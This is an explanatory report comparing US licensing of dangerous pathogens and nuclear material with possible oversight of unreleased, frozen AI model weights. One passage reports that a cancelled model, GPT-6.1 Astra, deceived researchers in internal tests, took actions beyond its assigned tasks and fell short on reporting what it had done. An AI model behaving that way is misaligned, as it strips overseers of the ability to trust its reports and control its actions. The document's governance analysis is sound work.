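# Security plans for private holders of dangerous pathogens and nuclear materials, and their use for unreleased AI model weights

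## The two licensing systems and the case of frozen model weights

In the United States, a private company or university needs federal permission to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or plutonium. Permission comes through one of two separate licensing systems. One covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture. The other covers special nuclear material, which in US law means plutonium and enriched uranium. In both systems, the organization that holds the material protects it day to day, but the government has a say in who may hold it, who may have access to it, how the holder plans to prevent theft, and which parts of that plan the holder may change without approval.

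Some AI developers now keep model weights that they consider too risky to release. The two licensing systems were not designed for AI, but they are working examples of how a government can supervise a private organization that holds something dangerous and does not intend to sell it.

### Select agents

The list is public. In August 2026, the human health section of eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online edition of the regulation, had 36 entries, including abrin, a plant poison, and the plague bacterium. Eight more entries cover "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and livestock, such as anthrax and Nipah virus. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps further lists for diseases of animals and plants, such as foot-and-mouth disease. An asterisk marks the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, which are subject to extra security and personnel rules. They include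 smallpox, Ebola, anthrax and botulinum toxin.

Most of the regulation applies to toxins only when a researcher has more than a set amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. Living agents have no such minimum, presumably because anyone with one viable vial can grow more. The regulation also treats nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus as the virus itself. The Department of Health and Human Services can take a weakened strain off the list if it decides that the strain poses no severe threat, but the rules apply again if someone restores the strain's virulence.

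The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten people, USDA oversees those that threaten animals and plants, and the two share responsibility for the overlap agents. Their joint office is the Federal Select Agent Program, whose June 2026 summary of inspection reporting restates that anyone who possesses, transfers or works with a select agent must register. The regulation's definition of an "entity" that may apply includes federal and state agencies, universities, corporations, partnerships and sole proprietors. A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds a select agent in a patient's sample need not have registered beforehand, but it must then notify the program and either register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered holder.

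The pathogen licensing system grew out of two incidents. The program's own history begins with the 1995 arrest of a microbiologist who had ordered plague bacteria by mail. He was convicted of mail and wire fraud; prosecutors charged fraud because possessing the bacteria was not then a federal crime. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering rules on the shipping of dangerous agents, but these did not cover laboratories that kept agents without sending them to anyone. In autumn 2001, anthrax letters killed five people, an attack the FBI later attributed to a scientist at an Army laboratory. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended control from transfer to possession and use. This extension matters for the comparison with AI because a rule covering only transfers would not apply to model weights that a company neither sells nor shares.

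At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered holders. This is the latest annual figure; CDC's web page *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* has nothing newer than the September 2025 report. Each holder has a lead agency, which acts as its main contact.

| Type of holder | CDC leads | USDA leads | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| State or local government | 65 | 1 | 66 |
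| Commercial | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Federal government | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Private non-profit | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| All | 193 | 37 | 230 |

So at least 51 holders, or 22%, are private. The share could be as high as 58%, because the academic row includes both private and state universities. A slight majority of holders, 119, were registered for Tier 1 agents. In total, 8,902 people were approved for access, a few of them at more than one place, or about 40 approvals per holder.

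The number of registered holders has been falling for a decade. There were 291 in 2015, and 105 withdrew between then and the end of 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 told the program they no longer needed the agents. The number may fall again because the August 2026 regulation no longer includes three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. Those species topped CDC's list of the most commonly registered agents in 2024, and a laboratory registered only for them would have no more reason to stay in the program.

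### Special nuclear material

Nuclear licensing is older and began from the opposite position, with a federal monopoly on fissile material after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies under licence. Congress later split the agency that had both promoted and policed the industry, and since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian uses. A company or university with an NRC licence is called a licensee. The NRC does not regulate the government's weapons stockpile.

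Not all special nuclear material is equally useful to a bomb-maker, and the NRC scales its demands accordingly. NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* sets out three grades of strategic significance, high, moderate and low, with the strictest security rules for the first, Category I. What counts toward that category is strategic special nuclear material: plutonium, uranium-233, and the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. In NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* the threshold for Category I is any one of

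- 2 kilograms of plutonium,
- 2 kilograms of uranium-233,
- 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%.

A holder with a mixture adds it up by a rule in NRC's *Formula quantity*:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

and reaches Category I at 5,000. The factor of 2.5 is what makes the separate thresholds agree, since 2,000 grams of plutonium times 2.5 is 5,000. Take a plant with 3,000 grams of qualifying uranium-235 and 700 grams of plutonium. It scores 3,000 + 1,750 = 4,750 and stays just under the line; another 100 grams of plutonium puts it exactly on it. The formula counts the uranium-235 and not the metal around it, so a holder of uranium enriched to exactly 20% would need 25 kilograms of uranium to get there.

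These thresholds help to divide nuclear licensees into two kinds. The familiar kind operates power reactors. A power reactor's fresh fuel is uranium enriched to a few per cent, far below the 20% threshold, and cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Its spent fuel contains plutonium, but in assemblies so heavy and radioactive that they would be impractical to steal. A reactor's guards therefore mainly have to prevent sabotage, meaning an attack that damages the reactor or the spent fuel and spreads radioactivity.

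The other kind is the private fuel plant that works with weapons-usable uranium, and there are very few of them. When the NRC amended its accounting rules in December 2002, the Federal Register's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) put the number of licensed Category I facilities at two, the plants in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, that make fuel for the Navy's reactors. Such a plant must guard against sabotage and theft, including what the rules call diversion, in which an insider takes material out of the process a little at a time.

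The fuel plant is a closer comparison for model weights than the reactor, because the main worry is that someone will steal the weights and use them elsewhere. Reactors are still worth studying, because two fuel plants are a weak basis for general lessons. There are many more reactors, and much more of the public record on how security plans work in practice comes from them.

The nuclear rules are also under revision. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed changes to its security requirements in response to a May 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens. The proposal would replace some detailed instructions with performance criteria, which state the result a licensee must achieve but leave it more freedom in how to achieve it. The NRC estimated that the package, which also covers drug testing and work hours, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years,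 depending on the discount rate. The comment period closed on July 27.

### What the permission consists of

Permission to hold dangerous pathogens takes the form of a certificate of registration, which covers named select agents and named activities at one location for at most three years. Every registered holder has a government-approved Responsible Official, who must ensure that the holder follows the select agent rules. Nobody may access select agents without first passing a security risk assessment, a background check that the FBI runs against its records. For Tier 1 agents, the holder must also conduct a suitability assessment, judging for itself before and during access whether it can trust the person.

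In both systems the holder writes a security plan describing how it protects what it holds. A reactor licensee writes a set of four plans. The nuclear plans must be able to defeat a design basis threat, which is an attacker with stated numbers, skills and inside help. The biological plans have no equivalent standard. A nuclear licensee needs the NRC's approval before making any change to its plan that would decrease safeguards effectiveness.

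An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it. The definition covers senior executives as well as the guards and laboratory technicians people tend to picture, and in the AI case executives are the insiders who matter most.

### Model weights, unreleased and frozen

A neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, computes its answers by multiplying and adding with an enormous set of numbers. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the answers. The learned numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model with suitable software and chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

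Most of the public argument over AI concerns models that companies offer to customers. In a prominent exception, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided in late September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to do much better at long tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which relies on the New York Times, gives the more general reason that the model failed to meet safety standards.

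Those standards were OpenAI's own. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the launch and gave no new date. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some respects, for example by avoiding its tasks less often, but still fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling the user what it had done. OpenAI also ran the tests and made the decision, and it could revisit the standards, the tests or the decision.

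OpenAI dropped the launch but reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model comes out of the first and largest stage of training, before later stages teach it to behave like an assistant. Unreleased and frozen mean different things. A model is unreleased if the developer does not offer it to customers or the public, but the developer's own staff may use it all day to write code or produce training data for the next model. Frozen weights are in storage, and nobody trains them further or runs them except under a stated procedure. A model can also be released first and frozen later, if the developer retires it and keeps the file.

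GPT-6.1 Astra is unreleased, but whether it is frozen depends on which file one means. The weights of the version that failed the tests may or may not have been left unchanged. The base model, if the reports are right, is not frozen, because it is the starting point for more training, and each round produces a new file whose behaviour the earlier tests did not measure. A rule about frozen weights would therefore have to name particular files rather than the product, much as a certificate of registration names particular agents.

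The distinction also affects how hard the weights are to secure. People and programs across the company need access to a model in daily internal use, and every access route is also a way to take the weights out. Frozen weights have almost no legitimate users on an ordinary day, so a developer could lock them away far more tightly without disrupting its work much. They are more like a pathogen vial stored in a freezer than like anything else in an AI company, which is the reason for starting with them.

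An outside authority must agree to certain changes involving a registered laboratory's freezer, but no such authority exists for a frozen file of model weights. A developer's leaders can usually rewrite the company's own rules on who may access its weights, and developers have already revised their security policies more than once. These rules may work well against a thief or a careless engineer, but they restrain the leaders only for as long as the leaders want them to.

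## Registering the holder, its owners and a responsible official

A laboratory must have a certificate of registration before it receives any regulated pathogen. Federal regulations (42 CFR 73.7 to 73.9) cover how a laboratory can get, change or lose the certificate. The rules apply to both small companies and large universities, but the checks on the people in charge depend on the kind of holder.

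### The application

The holder applies to CDC or the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) on APHIS/CDC Form 1. If it wants only agents from the human health list, it sends the form to CDC. If it wants an overlap agent, or a mixture of human and agricultural agents, it can apply to either agency but not both. It must also name its Responsible Official. An individual can also register, and is then the Responsible Official.

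The FBI then runs security risk assessments on the organization, the proposed official and anyone who owns or controls the organization, and CDC or USDA decides whether to approve them. The agency may ask for the security plan and other required plans before it issues a certificate. It may also inspect the premises, but the rule does not require it to. The official must promptly report any change to the application details while the application is pending.

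Each certificate covers a single location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, provided the Responsible Official can do the job there. Its size therefore depends partly on how large an area one person can supervise. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* counts a whole campus or business complex as one location. A company with laboratories in two cities would presumably need two certificates, and therefore two officials, because the program's *Policy Statement* (2017) bars anyone from being Responsible Official at more than one registered entity.

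The holder's duties depend on the agents named on its certificate, so a laboratory registered for plague bacteria must follow all the rules for them even in a year when it has none. To end those duties, it has to remove the agent from its certificate or, if it has no agents left, ask in writing to end the registration.

To renew its certificate, a holder must resubmit its current plans. CDC usually inspects at the same time. CDC typically inspects a holder's entire select agent program no more than once every three years, according to *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services.

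### Owners and executives

Who counts as owning or controlling a holder depends on what kind of body it is.

| Kind of holder | Ownership test | Executive test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company or other private body | An individual who owns 50 percent or more of the entity, or 50 percent or more of its voting stock | Applies |
| Private university or 501(c)(3) charity | None | Applies |
| Government agency or accredited public university | Exempt | Exempt |

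A person meets the executive test if they have a managerial or executive role over the agents or the people with access to them. A tax-exempt research institute under section 501(c)(3) counts as a university for this purpose even if it does no teaching. The exemption for public bodies covers the checks on the organization and its owners, but the Responsible Official must still be checked. Of the 230 holders at the end of 2024, 97 were federal, state or local government bodies, so at least 42% were exempt, even without counting public universities.

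Owning exactly half of a company is enough to meet the ownership test, so two equal partners both count, but three founders with a third each do not. The test is harder to apply when some shares carry extra votes. A founder whose shares have ten votes each can outvote everyone else while owning well under half the stock. The text does not specify whether to count shares or votes, or how to treat a stake that someone holds through another company.

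If a firm has many investors, as the larger AI developers do, the ownership test may cover nobody, leaving only the executive test. That test clearly covers a research director who runs the laboratory. Whether it also covers a chief executive several levels up depends on how broadly the agency reads "managerial or executive capacity". A broad reading would include everyone in the chain of command above the laboratory.

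The FBI's check covers a person's past and associations, so a chief executive with a clean record who intended to cut the security budget would pass it.

### Refusing, suspending and revoking

The government may refuse an application, or suspend or revoke a certificate, on any of four grounds:

- The holder, its official or an owner falls into one of the restricted categories in federal criminal law, which include people convicted of serious crimes.
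- A federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects one of them of a terrorism offence, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent criminal organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power.
- The holder does not meet the requirements of the regulation.
- The government determines that the action is necessary to protect public health and safety.

The second ground requires only suspicion, not a charge or conviction. The fourth is broad, and would presumably let the agency refuse an owner who had passed the background check.

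A holder that loses its certificate must immediately stop all use of its pathogens, secure them against theft, loss or release, and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them. It has 30 days to appeal in writing, but the appeal goes to the department that made the decision, and a refusal or revocation stays in force until that department makes its final decision.

### Changing the certificate

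Before any change to the registration during the three years, the Responsible Official must apply to amend the certificate by submitting the relevant pages of the form. The rule's examples include a new Responsible Official, a change in ownership or control, a change in activities, and the addition or removal of an agent. The agency may inspect or ask for plans before it approves the change in writing, and the rule states that "no change may be made without such approval."

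The rule sets no deadline for the agency to answer a holder that asks to replace its official or start a new project. The same regulation gives the department 14 days to decide on a complete request to exempt an investigational product, such as an experimental drug that contains a select agent. An amendment can also disrupt a shipment. Permission to transfer an agent lasts 30 days, but it ends immediately if a change to either party's certificate alters the facts on which it was granted.

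Read literally, the amendment rule gives the government a say over the sale of a company. A buyer who takes half the shares becomes an owner under the ownership test, so the holder needs approval before the sale closes. The agency can refuse approval on the same four grounds as for a new application.

A nuclear licence also names its holder, and the NRC's control over transfers is wider. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids any transfer of a licence, including an indirect one through a transfer of control, unless the NRC finds that the transfer complies with the Act and consents in writing. The test is control, not a fixed percentage of ownership, so the sale of a licensee's parent company can require consent. The NRC also considers whether the new licensee has the technical skill and money to do the job, which the select agent rules on ownership do not mention. It is reasonable to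 check the finances of a company that will keep something dangerous for decades, since guards and alarms are easy costs to cut.

### Restricted experiments

The certificate limits a holder to named activities, and section 73.13 adds a further restriction on three kinds of experiment. Even a fully registered holder needs separate approval from the Department of Health and Human Services to

- deliberately give a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control in people, animals or agriculture;
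- make DNA containing the genes for a select toxin so potent that less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half of the animals exposed to it;
- create a hybrid of the SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19 by moving genetic material for virulence from one to the other.

The holder applies with supporting scientific information, and the department can attach conditions to its approval. The prohibition also covers possessing an experiment's products, so a laboratory cannot avoid it by having someone else do the experiment and send them. If the holder breaks the rules, the department can withdraw the approval or suspend or revoke the whole certificate.

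Few holders seem to do restricted experiments. In a sample of 22 holders that HHS OIG examined, one had approval for such experiments between 2013 and 2015. Thirteen others checked during their internal inspections that their planned work did not include any.

For frozen weights, the closest equivalent is further training. A developer with a permit to store a file of weights would need separate approval to train them further and to keep the resulting file.

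### The Responsible Official's job

A holder has one Responsible Official at a time, who must know the regulation and have the authority to act for the holder. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* lists the official's duties, which include keeping the registration accurate, limiting access to approved people, running at least one drill a year to test the holder's plans, and investigating why a procedure for killing an agent failed, if one does. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year and that the holder corrects any problems found.

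When CDC (2012) revised the rule, it said it wanted a single person in charge because it expected better compliance than under shared responsibility. The official can delegate tasks but remains responsible for the result. CDC also said that an outside consultant may advise the official but could not serve as the alternate, who takes over when the official is away, because a consultant would have no authority to act for the organization.

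The same revision required the official to have a physical presence at the holder, "not merely a telephonic or audio/visual" one. One commenter objected that the official at a university is often a senior administrator, such as a vice president for research, who cannot be based at the laboratory. CDC kept the requirement, saying that the official should be able to perform all the duties of the post. That calls for someone senior enough to give orders and close enough to see whether people follow them, and organizations have few such people. Program policy now requires the official or an approved alternate to be on site during normal business hours and available for emergencies at other times. The official may hold another job, though the Federal Select Agent Program advises against it, especially at large or complex institutions.

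CDC dropped another proposal, which would have required responsible officials to have appropriate training or expertise, after commenters raised concerns about how to meet it. The agency said it would continue to judge officials by how well they implement the rules.

If the official leaves, the holder must notify CDC or USDA immediately. It may continue to possess or use its agents only if it appoints a successor whom the government has already approved after a security risk assessment. A holder with no approved alternate could therefore be in breach the day its official resigns or dies. The regulation doesn't require alternates, but the program recommends having at least one.

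### Policing one's own employer

Responsible officials police the organizations that employ them and set their pay. Nothing in sections 73.7 or 73.9 protects an official from dismissal or gives the official a right to report directly to the board. The government must approve a successor, but its background check would not reveal whether management had picked someone more deferential. The paragraph on losing an official does not require the holder to say why the person left. A separate rule requires the holder to give a reason whenever it ends someone's access to select agents, and this would apply to an official who had such access.

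The program tries to make up for this in two ways. One is to insist that the official has real power. The manual's page on authority and responsibility calls for a position that employees recognise as authoritative, access to senior management, and the ability to make or influence budget decisions on repairs and security systems. A holder that withholds the necessary authority has, in the program's view, failed in one of its primary responsibilities. Still, *Responsible Official/Alternate Responsible Official Roles and Responsibilities* (2023), a set of Federal Select Agent Program training slides, included a poll asking officials whether they had authority to act for their organization. The slides do not include the answers.

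The official must also give staff the contact details of two hotlines, run by the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments, where they can report safety or security concerns anonymously. This lets staff raise concerns without going through management, including concerns about the official. The 2005 text in the Code of Federal Regulations did not list the hotlines or the physical presence requirement among the official's duties.

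There seems to be no published study of whether officials are independent enough. The nearest evidence comes from inspectors general. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on State, Local, Private, and Commercial Laboratories’ Compliance* (2008) covered audits of eight laboratories. All had appointed a Responsible Official, and all had at least one weakness that could have compromised their ability to prevent accidental or intentional loss of agents. Appointing an official did not prevent these weaknesses, but the summary does not tie them to pressure from employers.

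In its 2018 report, HHS OIG compared the two kinds of inspection more directly. It took 20 holders that had carried out at least one internal inspection between 2013 and 2015, and compared each holder's findings with those of CDC's 2015 renewal inspection. The table shows how many holders had problems found by internal inspections and how many had problems found by CDC, for four parts of the regulation.

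| Part of the regulation | CDC found problems | The holder found problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety | 19 | 10 |
| Security | 18 | 3 |
| Responsible Official | 9 | 0 |
| Access and background checks | 4 | 0 |

The third row gives the strongest evidence on independence. CDC found faults in how nine holders met the rules on the Responsible Official, while the holders' own inspections found none. Most of these faults fell under the paragraph of the rules that includes the annual inspection. At 13 of the 20 holders, the official led the internal inspections every year and so was in effect checking his or her own work.

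Timing explains some of the gap. Six holders inspected themselves after CDC's inspection, when they might already have fixed the problems. The other 14 inspected themselves about three months before CDC on average, so they had the chance to find the problems first. The sample was small and not random, so the figures do not describe all holders.

The reason the internal inspections missed so much is less clear. Some of CDC's inspectors blamed the limits of "self-policing" and an unwillingness to report bad results. The other possible explanation is confusion about the rules. Of the 24 inspectors surveyed, 23 said that unclear requirements or poor training hindered the internal inspections or CDC's oversight of them. One holder had done no internal inspections for three years because, it said, its previous official had not understood the job. CDC found 55 problems there, compared with a median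 of 13 at renewal inspections in that period. HHS OIG did not test whether inspections led by someone other than the official found more problems, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Misunderstanding the job and not wanting to embarrass the boss probably both played a part. Training might have helped with the misunderstanding, but it would do little for an official who understood the job and did not want to embarrass the boss. USDA inspects CDC's own laboratories, to avoid the concern that CDC is regulating itself.

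CDC accepted the inspector general's recommendations for clearer requirements and more training. In January 2024, USDA proposed adding its policies on Responsible Officials and internal inspections to its regulation (Federal Register, 2024), and CDC published a parallel proposal for its own rules. As of August 2026, the section of CDC's rules on the Responsible Official had not changed since 2017.

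## Deciding who may have access

Everyone with access to select agents, not only owners and officials, must pass the FBI's security risk assessment. People with access to Tier 1 agents must also pass the holder's suitability assessment. The FBI searches official records for facts such as a conviction, while the holder tries to judge whether it can trust the person. Nuclear plants do both kinds of checks and also test for drugs.

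### What counts as access

Under the select agent rules in the eCFR, a person has access to an agent if they possess it, which includes being able to carry, use or manipulate it, or if they have "the ability to gain possession" of it. A technician whose key card opens the freezer therefore has access even if she never opens it, and so does a manager who knows the combination to the lock.

Cleaners and repair workers do not need approval if an approved person escorts them continuously wherever they might reach an agent. Approved staff may not share their key cards or passwords, since a borrowed card would let in someone nobody had checked.

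This definition would suit model weights. A system administrator who has no permission to copy a file may be able to grant himself that permission in a minute, so he has the ability to gain possession. The definition is less clear about a chief executive who has no account on the system but can order the administrator to make the copy.

### The FBI's check

The applicant gives the FBI fingerprints and personal details. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 175b, lists the "restricted persons" who may not possess select agents at all. They are people who

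- are under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or have a conviction for one;
- are fugitives from justice;
- use controlled substances unlawfully;
- are in the United States unlawfully;
- have a formal commitment to a mental institution on their record, or a ruling by a court or similar body that they are mentally incompetent or dangerous;
- have a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
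- are citizens of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, or act for such a country's government;
- belong to a terrorist organization or act for one.

The government must refuse anyone in these categories. It may also refuse, limit or revoke access on the same grounds of suspicion or public safety that apply to a holder's registration.

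Approval lasts at most three years. A person whom the government refuses has 180 days to appeal in writing, compared with 30 days for a holder appealing over its registration. The extra time matters because a criminal record may be wrong or out of date, and correcting it can require papers from a distant court. The Responsible Official can ask for a faster check for good reason, such as a disease outbreak or a short visit by a prominent researcher. An approved person can have their status passed to another laboratory for a visit. If their own laboratory then ends their access, its Responsible Official must tell the other laboratory immediately.

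The government refuses few people, well under 1% of applicants in published counts. The check can still deter people, because the disqualifying categories are public. Someone with a serious conviction is unlikely to apply, and a laboratory is unlikely to put them forward. But the check mostly finds things that a court, an immigration office or the armed forces has already recorded. Drug use disqualifies an applicant, but the select agent rules do not require a drug test. Voluntary treatment for a mental illness is not disqualifying.

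### The holder's own judgement

For Tier 1 agents, the security plan must describe how the holder assesses people before giving them access and keeps assessing them afterwards. Staff must report incidents or conditions that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely or protect the agents. The holder must train staff in how to report and explain what happens after a report. It must also brief staff every year on insider threats, including how to recognise suspicious behaviour, and enrol everyone with Tier 1 access in an occupational health program.

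The regulation leaves the content of the assessment to the holder, including which references to check, how far back to look and what should disqualify someone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* suggests monitoring people through annual performance reviews, reviews of who has access and criminal record checks. These methods can reveal quite different things. A performance review might identify a scientist who has become hostile or erratic, but a laboratory could also treat it as a formality about publications and grants.

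The guidance also says that people should be able to report colleagues safely and anonymously, with protection for whistle-blowers. But the subject of a report can probably guess who made it if the laboratory has only six people or if only two people saw the incident. A junior researcher who reports the head of the laboratory risks losing a reference or a job.

The select agent rules let people appeal the government's decision, but they give no appeal to someone whom the government approved and the holder found unsuitable. The rules also provide no outside check on a holder that keeps a valuable scientist despite warning signs.

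The strictest personnel rule is for smallpox. Anyone with independent, unescorted access to the virus needs a Top Secret security clearance, which involves a federal investigation into the person's life that goes beyond a search of records. This is practical because so few people work with smallpox. Few people would work with frozen weights either, so a developer or government could investigate each authorised user in similar depth.

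### Access to a nuclear plant

The company that runs a power reactor decides who may enter without an escort. Under 10 CFR 73.56, it must check the applicant's identity, employment history, credit history, criminal history and reputation. The applicant takes a written personality test, and a psychologist interviews those whose scores raise concerns and everyone applying for certain critical jobs. A reviewing official at the company weighs the results. The company must offer an impartial internal review to anyone it turns down. Plants share access records so that someone barred from one site cannot simply apply to the next.

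The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last overhauled these rules in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which turned orders issued after the September 2001 attacks into permanent regulations and added new requirements. Once people have access, colleagues and supervisors must watch for changes in their behaviour and report them. Workers must also report their own arrests. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks every three or five years, depending on the job.

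The NRC itself decides who may have access at the few fuel plants that hold weapons-usable uranium, where theft is the main worry. Under 10 CFR Part 11, people whose jobs give them access to the material, or control over it, need a personal authorisation from the NRC, based on a federal background investigation.

A separate set of rules, 10 CFR Part 26, covers fitness for duty at both reactors and these fuel plants. Employers test workers for drugs and alcohol before giving them access, at random afterwards, when they appear impaired, and after certain accidents. Anyone who cheats on a test permanently loses access. Part 26 also limits working hours at reactors, because exhaustion in a guard or operator can be as dangerous as drunkenness.

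According to NRC figures, 25% to 30% of drug testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, usually by handing in someone else's urine or urine from a packet. In 2025 there were 1,174 violations, the most in five years, and a record 293 attempts to cheat, according to an NRC presentation cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026).

Reactor licensees must combine access checks, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection in an insider mitigation program, which they describe in the physical security plan. The program is meant to make it hard for even an insider who passes every personal check to do serious damage alone.

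### What the 2026 proposal would change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) June 2026 proposal would relax several of these checks. In the press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh said the security rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". These are the main changes for reactor personnel:

| Check | Now | Proposed |
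| --- | --- | --- |
| Random drug and alcohol tests for most licensee employees | 50% a year | 25% a year |
| Refresher training on fitness for duty | Every year | Every two years |
| Credit history | At first and then periodically | At first only |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year, but only if the supervisor rarely sees the person |
| Audit of the licensee's access program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
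| Audit of a contractor's access program | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |

At a testing rate of 50%, an employee is randomly tested once every two years on average, and at 25%, once every four. Moltzen reports that cutting the rate from 50% to 25% would eliminate an estimated 12,600 tests a year, which implies that the cut covers roughly 50,000 employees. The rate would stay at 50% for reactor operators, security staff, contractors and supervisors of important safety or security work.

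The NRC bases the cut on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as licensee employees. This difference is a good reason to test contractors more often, but it does not show how much the present testing rate deters drug use among employees. New York State similarly objected that the NRC had not analysed the likely effects of halving the rate. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also criticised the changes.

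Moltzen cites a reactor operator in Tennessee who tested positive for cocaine in a random test in July 2025 and had worked a shift at the controls before the result came back. The case shows that random tests can find people whom supervisors do not suspect. It is weaker evidence against the proposal, because operators would still be tested at the higher rate.

The NRC says that repeating the credit check adds little, and that criminal record updates and observation by colleagues are better at finding problems. But sudden debt can give an employee a reason to take a bribe, and it may not show in their behavior at work. The NRC's summary includes no figures on how often repeated credit checks have found a problem.

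Some of the changes might improve screening. Companies could use saliva for all drug tests, which would make it much harder to substitute a sample because a collector watches the donor give it. Companies could also run fewer periodic record checks if they joined an FBI service that automatically notifies them when an employee is arrested. These notices are more useful than periodic checks because they arrive within days of an arrest, while a check may not find it until years later.

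Under the proposal, a licensee could drop psychological assessments altogether if it showed that no attack its plan must guard against could cause a large release of radiation, even if guards and operators did not intervene. This option would mainly suit new reactor designs. The proposal would also change the standard for judging staff trustworthy from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance". The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice.

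The NRC defends the longer gaps between audits partly by pointing to its own inspections, but it is changing those too. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) lists access authorisation and fitness for duty among the separate inspection procedures that the agency is retiring. Two broader procedures will keep the parts the NRC considers most important for risk. Companies would therefore audit their own programs less often at the same time as the NRC stopped inspecting those programs separately.

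The proposal does not appear to be final, since Moltzen still described it as a proposal on September 17, 2026. The NRC has finished a different rule under the same executive order, on reusing test data from government reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency called that rule the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order.

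### The Ivins case

The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

The department's argument began with a flask of anthrax spores, labelled RMR-1029, that Ivins had created and kept. Genetic tests linked the spores in the letters to it. Investigators said they had ruled out the other people with access to the flask. They also pointed to the long evenings Ivins spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings, which he could not convincingly explain, and to what they saw as his attempts to mislead them.

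At the FBI's request, the National Academies had a committee of scientists review the laboratory evidence. In February 2011 the committee reported that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The spores in the letters had not come straight from the flask, so if it was the source, someone would have had to grow a new batch from it. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not consider the rest of the case or say whether Ivins was guilty.

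A month later, a panel of behavioural experts who had reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records with a federal court's permission reported that he already had a long history of serious mental disturbance when the Army hired him in 1980. He had been obsessed with a college sorority, burgled its houses and harassed a fellow researcher. In 2000, the year before the letters, he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a former colleague. The panel said that the Army could have discovered much of this. Ivins had signed forms allowing the Army to see his medical records, but nobody followed up, and he left things out when answering questions about his health.

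The panel thought this history should have kept Ivins away from anthrax, and that it supported the Justice Department's conclusion. Both judgements deserve some caution, because the panel never interviewed Ivins and knew whom the FBI had accused before it read his file. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had also advised the FBI on the investigation. If the FBI had the wrong man, the file shows only that the Army overlooked a troubled employee, and nobody knows what warning signs the real attacker gave.

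The federal background check did not exist in 2001, and it probably would not have stopped Ivins if it had. He had no serious conviction, and seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily is not a disqualification. He kept working with anthrax for years after the checks began in 2003, so he must have passed. The suitability assessment would work better in a case like his, if the holder reads the medical records and speaks to people who knew the applicant.

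### The argument over a national program

After Ivins's death, the government considered requiring a personnel reliability program for everyone with access to select agents. The armed forces run such programs for people who handle nuclear weapons. Supervisors and medical staff assess each person against set standards, continue to monitor them, and suspend those who fall short. The Army had already introduced one for its biological laboratories.

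The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, recommended against a national program in May 2009. It concluded that the burden on laboratories was not justified because there was too little evidence that the extra measures would stop an insider. It preferred to strengthen practices that good laboratories already followed, such as checking references thoroughly and encouraging staff to take responsibility for one another's conduct.

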